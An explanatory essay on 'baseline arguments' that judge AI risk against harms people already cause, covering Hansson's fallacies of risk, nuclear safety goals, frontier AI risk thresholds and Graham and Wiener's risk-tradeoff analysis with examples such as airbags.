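# Judging AI Risk Against the Harms People Already Cause: Baseline Arguments and Risk-Tradeoff Analysis

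## What a baseline argument claims

A baseline argument about artificial intelligence (AI) claims that people should accept an AI risk, or worry about it less, because the risk is no worse than a harm that already exists, usually one that people cause. The existing harm is the baseline. People make such arguments about road safety, medicine, whether a chatbot could help a terrorist, and human extinction. Some of these arguments are good, but their quality depends mostly on how the baseline connects to the decision at hand, and speakers often leave that connection out.

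Waymo, for example, runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities. On its public crash data page, *Safety Impact*, the company reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes through June 2026 than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its cars still occasionally hurt people, and the natural defense is that human drivers would hurt more.

Another example comes from the newspapers of September 2026. The researcher Jacob Coxon had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accusing it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the technology journalist Franzen (2026) replied that he worries less about AI killing everyone than about people using AI to kill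 and harm one another.

The last example responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) argues that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other causes, and a superintelligence might cure much of what kills them, so he compares building one to risky surgery for a fatal condition.

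### The common form, and what it lacks

Write H for the existing harm and R for the AI risk. The argument then runs:

1. People accept H, or H continues whether they accept it or not.
2. R is no larger than H.
3. So people should accept R, or give it little weight.

The conclusion does not follow, because premises 1 and 2 can both be true whether R adds to H or replaces it. Suppose H is 100 deaths a year and R is 50. If R adds to H, accepting R means 150 deaths instead of 100, and the existing 100 deaths don't justify 50 more. If the AI system replaces whatever causes H, accepting R means 50 deaths instead of 100, and the case for accepting it looks strong. In *Fallacies of Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses the term "sheer size fallacy" for concluding that a risk is acceptable just because it is smaller.

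The argument needs a further premise linking H to the decision about R, and this premise is quite different in each of the three examples. A Waymo car replaces a human driver on the same trip, so accepting R removes some of H, provided the passenger would otherwise have gone by car. Bostrom's premise is a forecast that superintelligence, if it goes well, would end many of the deaths he counts. Franzen does not offer AI as a remedy for human violence. His comparison bears on a decision only if attention is scarce, so that worrying about rogue machines takes attention away from misuse. His example also fits the argument awkwardly, because the harm he fears most comes from people using AI, and better AI could increase that harm.

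The word "accept" in Premise 1 raises a second difficulty. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, reports that the most common proposals for a level below which a lethal risk is of no concern are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. He adds that people do accept risks at these levels, which is different from the risks being acceptable. Many baselines include harms that people have not even accepted. People accept driving deaths in a sense, because they permit driving knowing that some of them will die of it. But cancer continues because medicine cannot yet stop it, so its death toll does not show how much new danger people would be willing to allow.

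### What "no larger" means

Premise 2 calls for a common measure. A risk is a possibility of harm. Its probability is how likely the harm is, and its severity is how bad the harm would be, for instance how many people would die. Expected harm combines the two. It is the sum, over the possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its harm:

expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

In Hansson's example, one event has a probability of 0.001 and would kill 50 people, and another has a probability of 0.1 and would kill one. The expected harm is 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 deaths for the first event and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 deaths for the second. Calling the first event "the smaller risk" is therefore right about probability, which is a hundred times lower, and expected harm, which is half as large, but wrong about severity, which is fifty times greater.

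This matters because people switch between the measures in everyday talk. Hansson lists five technical meanings of "risk", including the probability of an unwanted event and its expected value. A columnist who calls AI a smaller risk than nuclear war could mean either. *Understanding Hazards and Risks*, a chapter in the US National Research Council's *Improving Risk Communication* (1989), distinguishes the size of a possible harm, which it calls the hazard, from the risk. A district hit by a severe hurricane once in 200 years faces the same hazard as one hit by an equally severe hurricane once in 20 years, but a tenth of the risk.

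Expected harm is a sound guide when there are many similar cases. If a region can expect 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, about 100 more people really will die each year without them, because chance evens out over so many accidents. In a single choice between the two events above, chance does not even out, and nobody can know beforehand which choice will kill fewer people. Hansson sees no compelling reason to go by expected harm in such a case, taken in isolation. He adds that some outcomes, including nuclear war, are too extreme to be balanced by any number of other decisions. Human extinction is plainly another, so comparing expected harms may not settle a question about superintelligence, even though it would settle one about seat belts.

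### Compared with what?

"Compared with what?" is a fair reply to almost any alarm about a new technology, provided the answer is something that somebody could choose. People and organizations "never choose between risks", according to *Understanding Hazards and Risks*, because they choose between options that each bring both risks and benefits.

The chapter uses drinking water as its example. Early in the twentieth century, waterworks began adding chlorine to kill the organisms that cause typhoid, and the chlorine reacted to form chloroform and other chemicals that cause cancer. Experts agree that these cancers kill fewer people than typhoid once did, which is a good reason to prefer chlorinated water to untreated water. But that comparison doesn't help an engineer choose between chlorine and the other ways of preventing typhoid, which have hazards of their own.

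A baseline argument about AI should compare it with an alternative that the decision-maker could choose. A regulator deciding whether a company must test its model before release cannot choose a world without war, so pointing out that people start wars identifies a harm but not an alternative. A human driver is a real alternative to a driverless taxi, but so is a driverless taxi that avoids the most dangerous streets, and a comparison with the average driver leaves that option out.

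Bostrom thinks that those who would stop AI development write as if the choice were between a "risk-free baseline" and a risky venture, when life without superintelligence has dangers too. He is right, but his own simplest model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has only two options, launching a superintelligence at once or never. The paper later adds the option of waiting for safer methods, which changes the answer in many cases. When he posted the paper online, Bostrom also cautioned that it leaves out other important factors that affect which timeline would be best all things considered.

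### Five baselines

People compare AI with at least five different things, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

The most familiar baseline is human performance at a task. The test is whether a machine does the task with less harm than the person who would otherwise do it. This comparison suits decisions about whether to replace the person with the machine, and its result holds only for that task under the same conditions.

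Comparing AI risk with a harm accepted elsewhere is a much looser standard. Someone might argue that societies tolerate traffic deaths, so they should tolerate a smaller number of deaths from AI-assisted crime. But those deaths would be added to the traffic deaths, because the AI system would not replace any driving. At most, the comparison tests consistency. A person who tolerates traffic deaths but not deaths from AI-assisted crime owes a reason, and there may be several good ones.

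For dangerous knowledge, the usual baseline is what a wrongdoer could do without the system. If a would-be poisoner can find the same instructions in a library, a model that repeats them adds little. Baseline arguments concern this marginal risk, the harm a system adds to what would have happened without it. Marginal risk can be close to zero or alarming, whether the total harm poisoners do is large or small.

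Background risk is the danger that continues if nobody ever builds or uses the system. It comes up most in arguments about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, starts from the premise that a superintelligence could reduce most other threats, including those from synthetic biology. Delay would then give researchers more time to make AI safe but leave humanity exposed to the other threats for longer. McAleese concludes that delay tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the other risks, and tends to raise it if the risk from AI is relatively low. A change in the size of the background risk can therefore reverse the decision about whether to delay.

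Finally, a precaution can itself cause harm. Commercial canning made botulism rarer than it had been with home canning, but the lead solder in the cans introduced a poison that home canning jars did not contain. When an effort to reduce one risk creates or increases another, the second is called a countervailing risk. Opponents of AI regulation often have this kind of risk in mind, for example that rules meant to prevent a disaster might also hold back a medicine.

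Evidence for one of these comparisons is often irrelevant to another. A taxi's crash rate doesn't show whether a language model helps people make pathogens. A high background risk of engineered pandemics doesn't show that such a model is harmless either. If anything, it is a reason to examine more closely how much the model adds to that risk.

### Accepting a risk and ranking it

Line 3 of the argument joins two very different conclusions with an "or". Accepting a risk means deciding that some act may go ahead despite it, while giving a risk lower priority means deciding that money, attention or political effort should go to something else first.

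Much of what reads like acceptance of AI risk in the dispute of autumn 2026 only ranked that risk below other harms, which does not imply that developers may build whatever they like. Franzen sees "tremendous value" in political solutions and industry cooperation on AI security, but he fears misuse more. Hiltzik (2026), in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, tells readers to worry about the people behind the machines, and complains that warnings of extinction distract from lost jobs and the environmental damage done by data centers. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, likewise holds that AI is already doing harm and that constant focus on the end of the world has made matters worse. Both also think extinction improbable, but that is a claim about R itself and needs no baseline. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) makes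 an older and starker version of the argument. It argues that as dangerous biotechnology spreads, a superintelligence would add less and less extra risk, and concludes that work against machine superintelligence would itself threaten humanity if it drew people away from the biological danger.

Bostrom argues that, judged by the interests of people now alive, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. This is a much stronger conclusion than Franzen's ranking, and unlike a ranking, it depends on the benefits, the alternatives and the timing.

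Ranking dangers requires asking how much good the next dollar or hour would do, as well as how large each danger is. A huge danger that nobody can affect may deserve less effort than a modest one that is easy to fix. Whether a risk is acceptable and how much priority it deserves are also separate judgments, and they can point in opposite directions. A city permits cars and still pays for traffic lights, after asking whether the lights are the best use of its money. A household may worry far less about gas leaks than about heart disease, but nobody in it will strike a match near a leak. Similarly, even if misuse by people is the greater danger, it can still be reckless to conclude that nobody needs to check whether AI systems stay under control.

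### How common such arguments are

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. They recorded each argument as a chain of premises leading to a conclusion, then grouped the chains by their causal story. On the optimistic side of the extinction debate, five groups are baseline arguments or similar to them, and these account for 24 of the 101 entries. This report adds the two right-hand columns below, which sort the five groups by baseline and conclusion.

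| Argument | Chains | Baseline | Usual conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is human misuse, not AI acting by itself | 8 | Harm that people do, with AI as their tool | Lower priority for autonomous AI |
| Superintelligence would solve other threats to survival | 6 | Background risk | Accept the risk |
| Other catastrophic threats outweigh AI | 5 | Mostly background risk | Lower priority |
| Fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions | 4 | Harm done by a precaution | Reject the restrictions |
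| Language models give no real help with bioweapons | 1 | What a wrongdoer could do without the system | Give the risk little weight |

These counts come from a single podcast, so they show that people make these arguments but not how widely the public holds them. Of all 1,943 conclusions about AI in the collection, 76% rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and that the language models had to infer. Speakers left unstated about one in ten of their factual premises, roughly a third of their causal premises, and more than two-fifths of their value judgments. In a baseline argument, the death toll from cars or wars is a factual premise, while the link from that toll to a decision about AI is a causal claim or a value judgment, which speakers more often leave unstated.

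When Koçak and colleagues analyzed the sources of the dispute over extinction risk, they found that about two-thirds of the disagreements were about causes and forecasts, and only 19% were about present facts. A more exact count of the people killed by other people would therefore leave most of the dispute unresolved.

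## Why one accepted harm does not justify another

Hansson's *Fallacies of Risk* describes ten mistakes, starting with the sheer size fallacy, which he considers one of the most common. Someone commits it by arguing that because X is accepted and Y is a smaller risk than X, Y should be accepted too. In one of his examples, somebody defends a chemical exposure by saying that lightning is more dangerous. Both premises may well be true, but a worker who accepts the chemical still faces the risk from lightning. Hansson argues that a comparison can guide a decision directly only when it is between "alternatives in one and the same decision". Someone deciding about a pesticide should compare it with other pesticides, or with ways of growing the crop without one.

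One popular version of this reasoning is that people should worry less about terrorism because bathtub falls kill more people. The journalist Justin Fox calls this the "Bathtub Fallacy", a term Lawfare has discussed. Governments don't have to choose between preventing bathtub falls and preventing terrorism. Terrorism can also cause a catastrophic number of deaths in a single year, which bathtub falls do not.

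### What people accept along with a risk

Hansson argues that people usually accept a risk as part of a package that also includes its benefits and whatever else bears on the choice.

A patient may accept an operation with a 1 in 100 chance of death because it will remove a tumor, then refuse a food dye with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death because it only brightens the icing on a cake. These choices are consistent, but if only the size of the risk mattered, accepting the operation would commit the patient to accepting the dye.

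Hansson's list also includes the converse fallacy, that people must reject a risk because they have already rejected a smaller one. By that reasoning, a patient who refused the dye would also have to refuse the operation. People who want to stop AI development can commit this fallacy as easily as their opponents commit the original. One example is the argument that nobody would board a plane with a 1 in 20 chance of crashing, so nobody should build an AI system with a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone. People refuse that plane because they lose only an hour by waiting for a safer one. Someone escaping an erupting volcano might well board it. The conclusion about AI may still be right, but the case for it would have to rest on what AI offers, what the alternatives are and how bad extinction would be.

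The plane also differs from the AI system in that its passengers decide for themselves whether to take the risk. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* points out that it matters whether people endanger themselves or somebody else to earn a fortune, even if the expected harm is the same. Hansson (2000) builds an approach on this distinction in *Seven Myths of Risk*. He objects to the principle that a risk is acceptable whenever total benefits outweigh total risks, because it ignores who bears the risks and who gets the benefits. A polluting factory may benefit Sweden as a whole while its neighbors bear all of the health risk and receive a much smaller share of the money.

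Hansson proposes instead that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to danger by others. This right holds unless something overrides it, and except in unusual cases, only the exposed person's own interest should do so. Someone must then justify exposing a particular person to a risk, not just show that the risk is acceptable in general.

Read strictly, this test would forbid a great deal, since every car that passes Ms Smith's house endangers her slightly. Driving can probably pass because she uses the roads too, or at least depends on the ambulances and delivery vans that do. The number of road deaths she already tolerates doesn't help justify exposing her to a dangerous AI model, and a justification is harder to find if the company offers no service in her country and she has no vote in the country that regulates it.

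### When comparing risks does help

The best reply to Hansson is that comparisons can show people where they are spending money badly. Suppose a government spends $10 million for each life it saves on the railways but turns down road improvements that would save a life for $100,000. Moving $10 million from rail to road would lose one life and save a hundred. Wolff, in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, grants that putting numbers on risks can reveal such waste, which is why people often call current practice irrational. The comparison also meets Hansson's condition if one budget pays for both, because rail safety and road safety are then alternatives in the same decision.

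Critics answer that the numbers leave out things that matter, such as public concern about certain kinds of accident, and Wolff agrees that current methods are inadequate. Hansson goes further and calls a single standard for every part of society a "technocratic dream". He points out that traffic safety is tied to town planning, and breast cancer screening to the rest of preventive medicine. These ties make some differences in spending reasonable, but they hardly excuse a hundredfold difference that nobody in the government can explain.

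Regulators have used existing risks to set limits on new ones, not just to check for consistency. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found that regulators mainly set these limits by studying the risks people already take or by copying other industries. Few regulators have systematically used the third method the paper identifies, weighing costs against benefits.

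### Reading acceptable risk from behavior

The engineer Chauncey Starr made the first of these methods famous in 1969. Economists call it revealed preference, because it infers what people want from what they do instead of asking them. Starr compared the death rates of various activities with estimates of their monetary benefit to find the balance that society had settled on. This improves on the sheer size argument because it takes account of benefits and, to some extent, consent. Starr's best-known finding was that people accept risks about a thousand times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with the same benefit. So by Starr's own evidence, the risk people accept when they ski is a poor guide to the risk a company may impose on them.

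Starr later applied similar thinking to nuclear reactors. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes his 1981 proposal. He suggested an upper limit equal to the risks of routine living that people normally accept, about 1 death per 10,000 people a year. Designers would aim for a much lower risk, about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone, and the gap between the limit and the target would allow for errors in the estimates.

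The method assumes that people know the risks they run and have chosen them. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), an essay on risk communication, casts doubt on this by arguing that drivers fail to estimate the danger of a crash at all while driving, rather than underestimating it. It adds that people took to seat belts largely to avoid a ticket and to set their children an example. If so, the road death rate reflects habit and inattention as much as preference. An average also doesn't show who bears the risk. A rate of 1 in 10,000 might mean that everyone runs the same small risk, or that a few people living beside a plant run a large one.

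### The American nuclear safety goals

The 1954 US law that governs civilian reactors required "adequate protection" of the public but never defined the term. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, the official inquiries urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to state its philosophy. The NRC proposed safety goals in 1982, tested a revised version starting in 1983 and adopted a final policy in 1986.

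The goals come with two numerical limits, both taken from risks that people already bear:

- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For the population within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

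Suppose ordinary accidents kill 50 of every 100,000 people a year. Under the NRC's limit, reactor accidents could then add at most 0.05 deaths per 100,000, or an annual risk of 1 in 2,000,000 for each person. The sheer size argument would have allowed up to 50 added deaths per 100,000, which would double residents' risk of accidental death. The NRC instead used the existing death rate to set how small the added risk had to be.

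The goals also deal fairly well with benefit and with who bears the risk. Under the 1983 version, the danger to society should be no greater than that of "viable competing technologies" for generating electricity. For a country that needs the electricity, coal is an alternative to nuclear power. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety had earlier estimated that pollution from coal kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, and proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output. The one-mile rule measures the risk to the people closest to the reactor, which would almost vanish in a national average. These people have not individually consented, but they are at least few enough to identify and consult.

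Still, the 0.1% figure is a judgment about what counts as insignificant and cannot be derived from accident statistics. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, which is 20 times looser than the limit in the example above, and Starr's upper limit was 200 times looser. The percentage also doesn't limit how many technologies may each add that much risk. If a thousand did, they would double the baseline.

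Nobody could check the cancer limit by counting deaths, either. Hansson writes that, as a rule of thumb, studies of disease in a population reliably detect an increase only if it is about 10% or more, a hundred times what the limit allows. Compliance therefore has to be judged by calculations about accidents that have mostly never happened. The NRC told its staff to use the numbers to aid professional judgment, not replace it. The policy was never a regulation, but it shaped the guidelines the agency uses when it considers requiring new safety measures at existing plants. The 1983 version left out sabotage because the NRC saw no basis for measuring it.

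### Borrowing these limits for AI

When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, AI companies had begun to define model abilities that would trigger extra precautions, but did not seem to have risk thresholds, which are limits on the probability and severity of harm they would accept. One such threshold might be that releasing a model must not raise the probability of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

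An AI company that copied its risk limit from another industry could find a precedent for almost any model, because limits for large accidents vary so widely. Many regulators agree on a limit of about 1 in 1,000,000 a year for the death of an individual, but for an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits range from 1 in 1,000,000 a year to 1 in 100 billion. Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit for transporting dangerous substances and a Swiss one for fixed installations and tunnels. The level the British regulator considers acceptable is a thousand times higher than the level the Swiss regulator considers unacceptable.

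Benefits are also hard to compare across industries. Maritime regulators used airline revenue to work out how much benefit must accompany each expected death in aviation, then applied that ratio to ships. Much of what AI might contribute, such as basic scientific discoveries, may never appear in any company's revenue. Koessler and colleagues conclude that AI's benefits may not be comparable to those of any other industry, so regulators may have to weigh its costs and benefits directly. Doing so would identify the benefits that come with the risk, but it would not by itself answer Hansson's complaint about Ms Smith, since a large total benefit can still go to other people.

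The nuclear goals also lose much of their fairness when applied to AI. Regulators can identify the people who live near a reactor and protect or consult them, but a cyberattack or an engineered disease can reach people anywhere. The NRC could also exclude sabotage and still have a useful rule about accidents, while a rule for AI that ignored deliberate misuse would miss many of the harms that worry regulators most.

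Because there are few past incidents to study, estimates of severe AI risks depend mostly on modeling and expert judgment, and a company that must stay below a risk threshold has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore want thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, and would prefer regulators to set them. Hansson would presumably agree that regulators should set the thresholds, although he would not leave the decision to their scientists. He uses the term "technocratic fallacy" for the step from "science can tell us how dangerous X is" to "scientists should decide whether X is acceptable".

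The practice of setting a limit on risk before estimating it does carry over to AI. A company that has already stated the most harm it will risk cannot so easily decide after testing that whatever it found is tolerable.

### Extinction and car crashes

Comparisons can also exaggerate a danger. In spring 2016, newspapers and magazines reported that an extinction event was over five times more likely to kill their readers than a car crash was. The claim came from *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), a report on dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and, in the longer run, AI.

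The car figure was reliable. *Don't Worry About Car Crashes* (Geier, 2016) gave an American's chance of dying in a crash as 1 in 9,395 a year, or 1 in 120 over a lifetime, which is about 0.8% and not the 1.2% Geier stated. The extinction figure, 0.1% a year, is about nine times the annual crash figure. The "five times" probably comes from a longer period and a higher crash risk. A chance of 0.1% a year adds up to about 9.5% over a century, and BioEdge, a bioethics news site, put the risk of dying in a crash at below 2% in its account of the report.

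The 0.1% came from the Stern Review, the British government's study of the economics of climate change. One reason to give less weight to people in the distant future is that they may never exist. To account for this, the Stern Review assumed a 0.1% annual chance of extinction, which was not estimated from evidence.

*Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* traces how the assumption came to be reported as fact. The text of the 2016 report said that the Stern Review "suggested" a 0.1% chance, which was accurate but easy to misread. A full-page quotation in the same report called the number an "estimate" but introduced it with "if". *The Atlantic* built an article on the comparison and dropped the "if". After a critic on Tumblr checked the Stern Review, the Global Priorities Project, which had published the report, posted a correction that linked to the critic. *The Atlantic* changed its article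 and admitted in a note that it had presented a modeling assumption as "a vetted scholarly estimate". The note gave the assumption as .01, which is ten times too high.

A comparison is only as good as its weaker number. The crash figure comes from counting a great many deaths, and even Geier's slip changed it by less than half. The other figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, and the ratio changes with it:

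| Assumed chance of extinction per year | Compared with an American's chance of dying in a crash |
|---|---|
| 0.18% | 17 times as likely |
| 0.1% (Stern Review's assumption) | 9 times as likely |
| 0.01% | About equally likely |
| 0.001% | About one-eleventh as likely |

The top row roughly matches a better-known estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, if the risk is spread evenly over the years. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture, reports his estimate as a 1 in 6 chance of extinction over the coming century, although Ord's figure covers every kind of existential catastrophe. The 2016 claim may therefore have been too modest. But Ord's number is a considered judgment, and the lecture notes that nobody can calculate such probabilities as an insurer would. His estimate is a better source for the comparison than an assumption, but it is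 still far less certain than a count of road deaths.

None of this supports ignoring the risk of extinction. An unknown probability is not necessarily low, and *Fallacies of Risk* describes two more mistakes that treat missing knowledge as a reason to do nothing. One is to take no action until science has proved the danger. The other is to postpone a decision because more information will come, which will still be true next year.

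The report's underlying point also still holds after the correction. People take precautions against car crashes even though any one driver will probably never die in one, so a low probability doesn't justify ignoring a possible catastrophe. This argument requires only that the risk is not negligible and that a precaution is worth taking. The second condition is harder to meet, because people still disagree about what would make extinction less likely, whereas any driver can list ways to avoid a crash.

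## How risk-tradeoff analysis compares risks

Whether a precaution is worth taking depends partly on the new dangers it creates. Doctors have long had to think this way, because drugs have side effects and operations sometimes kill the patient. Graham and Wiener (1995), in *Risk vs. Risk*, argued that governments should think about safety rules the same way. They called their method risk-tradeoff analysis and, with colleagues at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, applied it to cases including drinking water, fuel economy and elderly drivers.

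Because the method compares the options in a single decision, as Hansson requires, any harm that is the same under every option drops out.

### The four steps

Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, summarizes the method in three verbs: confront, compare and innovate. In practice, confronting the risks takes two steps, so the method has four steps. For example, a company could use them to decide how its chatbot should respond when a user mentions suicide.

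1. Name the target risk, the risk that the precaution is meant to reduce. Here it is the risk that the chatbot's answer makes a suicidal person more likely to act.
2. For each option, list the countervailing risks it would create or increase, and the ancillary benefits, which are reductions in other risks. If the chatbot refuses to discuss the subject, a person who has told nobody else may give up looking for help. Refusing might also have a small ancillary benefit, since the company would store fewer intimate confessions for a hacker to steal.
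3. Compare the options by their whole effect on risk, including but not limited to the target risk.
4. Look for a risk-superior move, an option that reduces the target risk and the countervailing risk together. The company might connect the user to a trained counselor within a minute or so, which could be better than either refusing or carrying on as normal.

Wiener (1998) had earlier worked out the comparison with medicine in detail in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*. "Iatrogenic" describes harm caused by medical treatment. Wiener cites a study of more than 30,000 hospital records in New York, which found that care injured patients in 3.7% of hospital stays and that 14% of those injuries were fatal. At the same rate nationwide, hospital care would kill over 150,000 Americans a year, more than car crashes and workplace accidents combined. Nobody concludes from this that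 hospitals should close, and Wiener takes a similar view of safety regulation. He thinks it has almost surely done more good than harm, though it could do better.

The medical comparison also helps decide what belongs on the list in step 2. Countervailing risks correspond to a drug's side effects, which would exist even if care were free and unlimited. They don't correspond to the neglect of some patients when a hospital has too few doctors. Some analysts also count the deaths that may follow when expensive rules leave people poorer. Wiener treats those separately because any policy that lowers incomes could cause them, whether or not it was meant to improve safety. His distinction resembles the one between ranking a risk and accepting it. A government has to rank dangers because its money is limited, but it would need to compare a rule's side effects with its benefits even if it had unlimited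 money.

Risk-tradeoff analysis counts only the harm that a protective measure adds. Workers who remove asbestos from a school may breathe it in or fall off a ladder, but they would have faced risks in other jobs too. The countervailing risk of the cleanup is the difference between the risks of the two jobs. Wiener suspects that some of the best-known examples of countervailing risk are exaggerated because analysts counted the total risk instead.

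### Four types of tradeoff

Graham and Wiener sort tradeoffs by whether the new risk is of the same kind as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. The AI examples below are hypothetical.

| Type | Kind of risk | People affected | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same | To prevent cyberattacks on businesses, a developer stops its model from explaining software flaws. Businesses that used the model to find their own flaws now leave more of them open to attack. |
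| Risk substitution | Different | Same | A hospital adjusts its AI scan reader to miss fewer cancers. The same group of patients has more needless biopsies, and some biopsies cause infections. |
| Risk transfer | Same | Different | Large banks learn to block callers who use AI to imitate a customer's voice. The criminals start calling small banks instead. |
| Risk transformation | Different | Different | A company pays workers to read and filter disturbing chatbot output. Users see less of it, but the work damages the workers' mental health. |

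A single policy can produce several types at once. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's 1996 review of the book, describes Graham's chapter on the American fuel economy rules. Cars that use less gasoline are cheaper to run, so people drive them more, which offsets part of the fuel saving. The rules also led manufacturers to make smaller cars, in which people were more likely to die in a crash. Crash deaths are a different kind of risk from the air pollution that the rules reduced.

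Regulators can easily miss a countervailing risk of a different kind, because another agency is often responsible for it. An official whose job is clean air has little reason to look up crash statistics. Regulators can also easily miss risks that move to different people. According to Esty, the book's most powerful explanation for bad tradeoffs is that regulators often ignore effects on people who are scattered, unorganized or outside their jurisdiction.

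The second question also matters for fairness. The hospital patients in the table bear the new risk and get the benefit, so the hospital can at least ask them whether they prefer fewer missed cancers or fewer needless biopsies. The customers of the small banks face more fraud and get nothing in return. Hansson's objection about Ms Smith, who bears a danger for other people's benefit, therefore applies most strongly to transfers and transformations.

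### Seven criteria of comparison

Wiener lists seven respects in which risks differ: probability, severity, population, uncertainty, type of impact, timing and fairness of distribution.

The total expected harm from a risk depends on its probability, its severity and how many people face it. In a 1980 case about benzene, US Supreme Court Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that some risks are plainly acceptable and others plainly unacceptable. His example of an acceptable risk was a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water. His example of an unacceptable one was a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling gasoline vapors that contain benzene. But if 200 million people each had five such drinks a day, the water would kill 365 of them a year, whereas the vapors would kill one person in a workforce of a thousand.

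Wiener mentions population, but his main complaint is that Stevens judged each risk without considering what people would have to do to avoid it. People might be right to accept the risk from benzene if every way of reducing it would create a larger risk, and to refuse the risk from chlorinated water if they could avoid it without side effects. The same complaint applies to an AI company that borrows its risk limit from aviation or chemicals, because the limit doesn't reflect what the company would have to do, or not do, to stay below it.

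Analysts are most likely to bias a comparison, often without meaning to, when they deal with uncertainty. Cautious regulators tend to assume the worst about the target risk. Wiener points out that a rule based on an inflated target risk may be strict enough to do more harm than it prevents. He also cites the political scientist Howard Margolis, who accuses regulators of a double standard in which they believe weak evidence about the target risk but demand hard proof of any countervailing risk. In disputes about AI, people can apply this double standard in either direction. Somebody who fears a catastrophe may accept a rough guess at its probability while demanding proof that delaying AI would lead to deaths, and an enthusiast may do the reverse.

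People also care about the type of impact, even when every outcome is death. In one survey that Wiener cites, people preferred death from a sudden injury to death from cancer by a factor of about two. A comparison that counts only deaths treats the two as equal and leaves out nonfatal harms, such as the loss of privacy or of a job.

Timing matters because some harms occur immediately, while others take decades to develop, leaving time to find a cure or change course. To judge fairness, an analyst has to ask who gains, who loses, and whether the losers had any say.

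No formula turns these seven criteria into one number. Some supporters of risk analysis would like one, and Esty reports that environmentalists feared such a formula because the benefits of protecting nature are harder to measure than the costs. But a decision made without comparing risks still favors one over another, and Wiener argues that it does so arbitrarily.

### Airbags and the risk protection frontier

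Graham and Wiener borrowed a diagram from economics to illustrate risk tradeoffs. The vertical axis shows protection against the target risk, and the horizontal axis shows protection against the countervailing risk. A curve they call the risk protection frontier slopes down from left to right. Each point on it is the best that society can do with its present methods and resources, so more protection against one risk means less against the other.

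Car airbags give the curve a concrete meaning. A bag that inflates with great force protects adults well but can kill a child in the front seat. In 1997 the US road safety agency published the totals since the bags came into use in the 1980s:

| Airbag | Lives saved | People killed by the bag |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's side | 1,500 | 19 drivers |
| Passenger's side | 164 | 32 children |

The powerful passenger airbag is at the upper left of the curve because it protects adults well but not children. Weakening or disconnecting the airbag moves it down and to the right, where fewer children die but more adults do.

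Wiener accepts that a rule should do more good than harm, but only as a minimum. In his notation, this means that the reduction in the target risk, ΔTR, must be larger than the increase in countervailing risk, ΔCR. The best option is the one with the largest difference, ΔTR − ΔCR. The powerful passenger bag passes the minimum test, with a difference of 164 − 32 = 132 lives. Its defenders could have made a respectable baseline argument, since on these figures it saved about five people for each child it killed. But suppose a weaker bag would have saved 150 people and killed 8 children (these figures are invented). It would also have passed the test, and its difference of 142 would have made it better by ten lives. Wiener then subtracts the money and other resources that each option uses, so a rule can do more good than harm and still not be worth the resources it uses.

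Wiener rejects two simpler rules. The first, "do no harm," would have kept passenger airbags out of cars, saving 32 people but letting 164 others die. The second is the opposite rule of ignoring side effects, which Wiener finds in the work of the political scientist Charles Lindblom. Lindblom thought an agency could safely neglect some important consequences of its policies because other agencies would watch over the interests it overlooked. Wiener replies that many interests have no agency watching over them.

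Children in the front seat, for example, have no vote and did not choose the car, while many of the adults the bags save chose not to wear a seat belt. Someone who takes this difference seriously might reject the powerful bag despite its favorable total, or at least give each child's death more weight than an adult's.

In his 2020 essay, Wiener gives two examples of risk-superior moves, which made it possible to protect children without giving up the protection of adults. One was to require children to ride in the back, where they are out of reach of the front airbag and safer in a crash anyway. The bag can then still protect an adult in front at full strength. The other was a smarter airbag that adjusts how it inflates to suit the person in the seat. On the graph, each change moves the whole curve outward.

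Moving children to the back seat did not require a new invention. The dilemma had seemed unavoidable partly because people assumed that a child would sit in front. Baseline arguments about AI often overlook options in the same way. For example, a comparison with human drivers may leave out the option of a driverless taxi that avoids the most dangerous streets.

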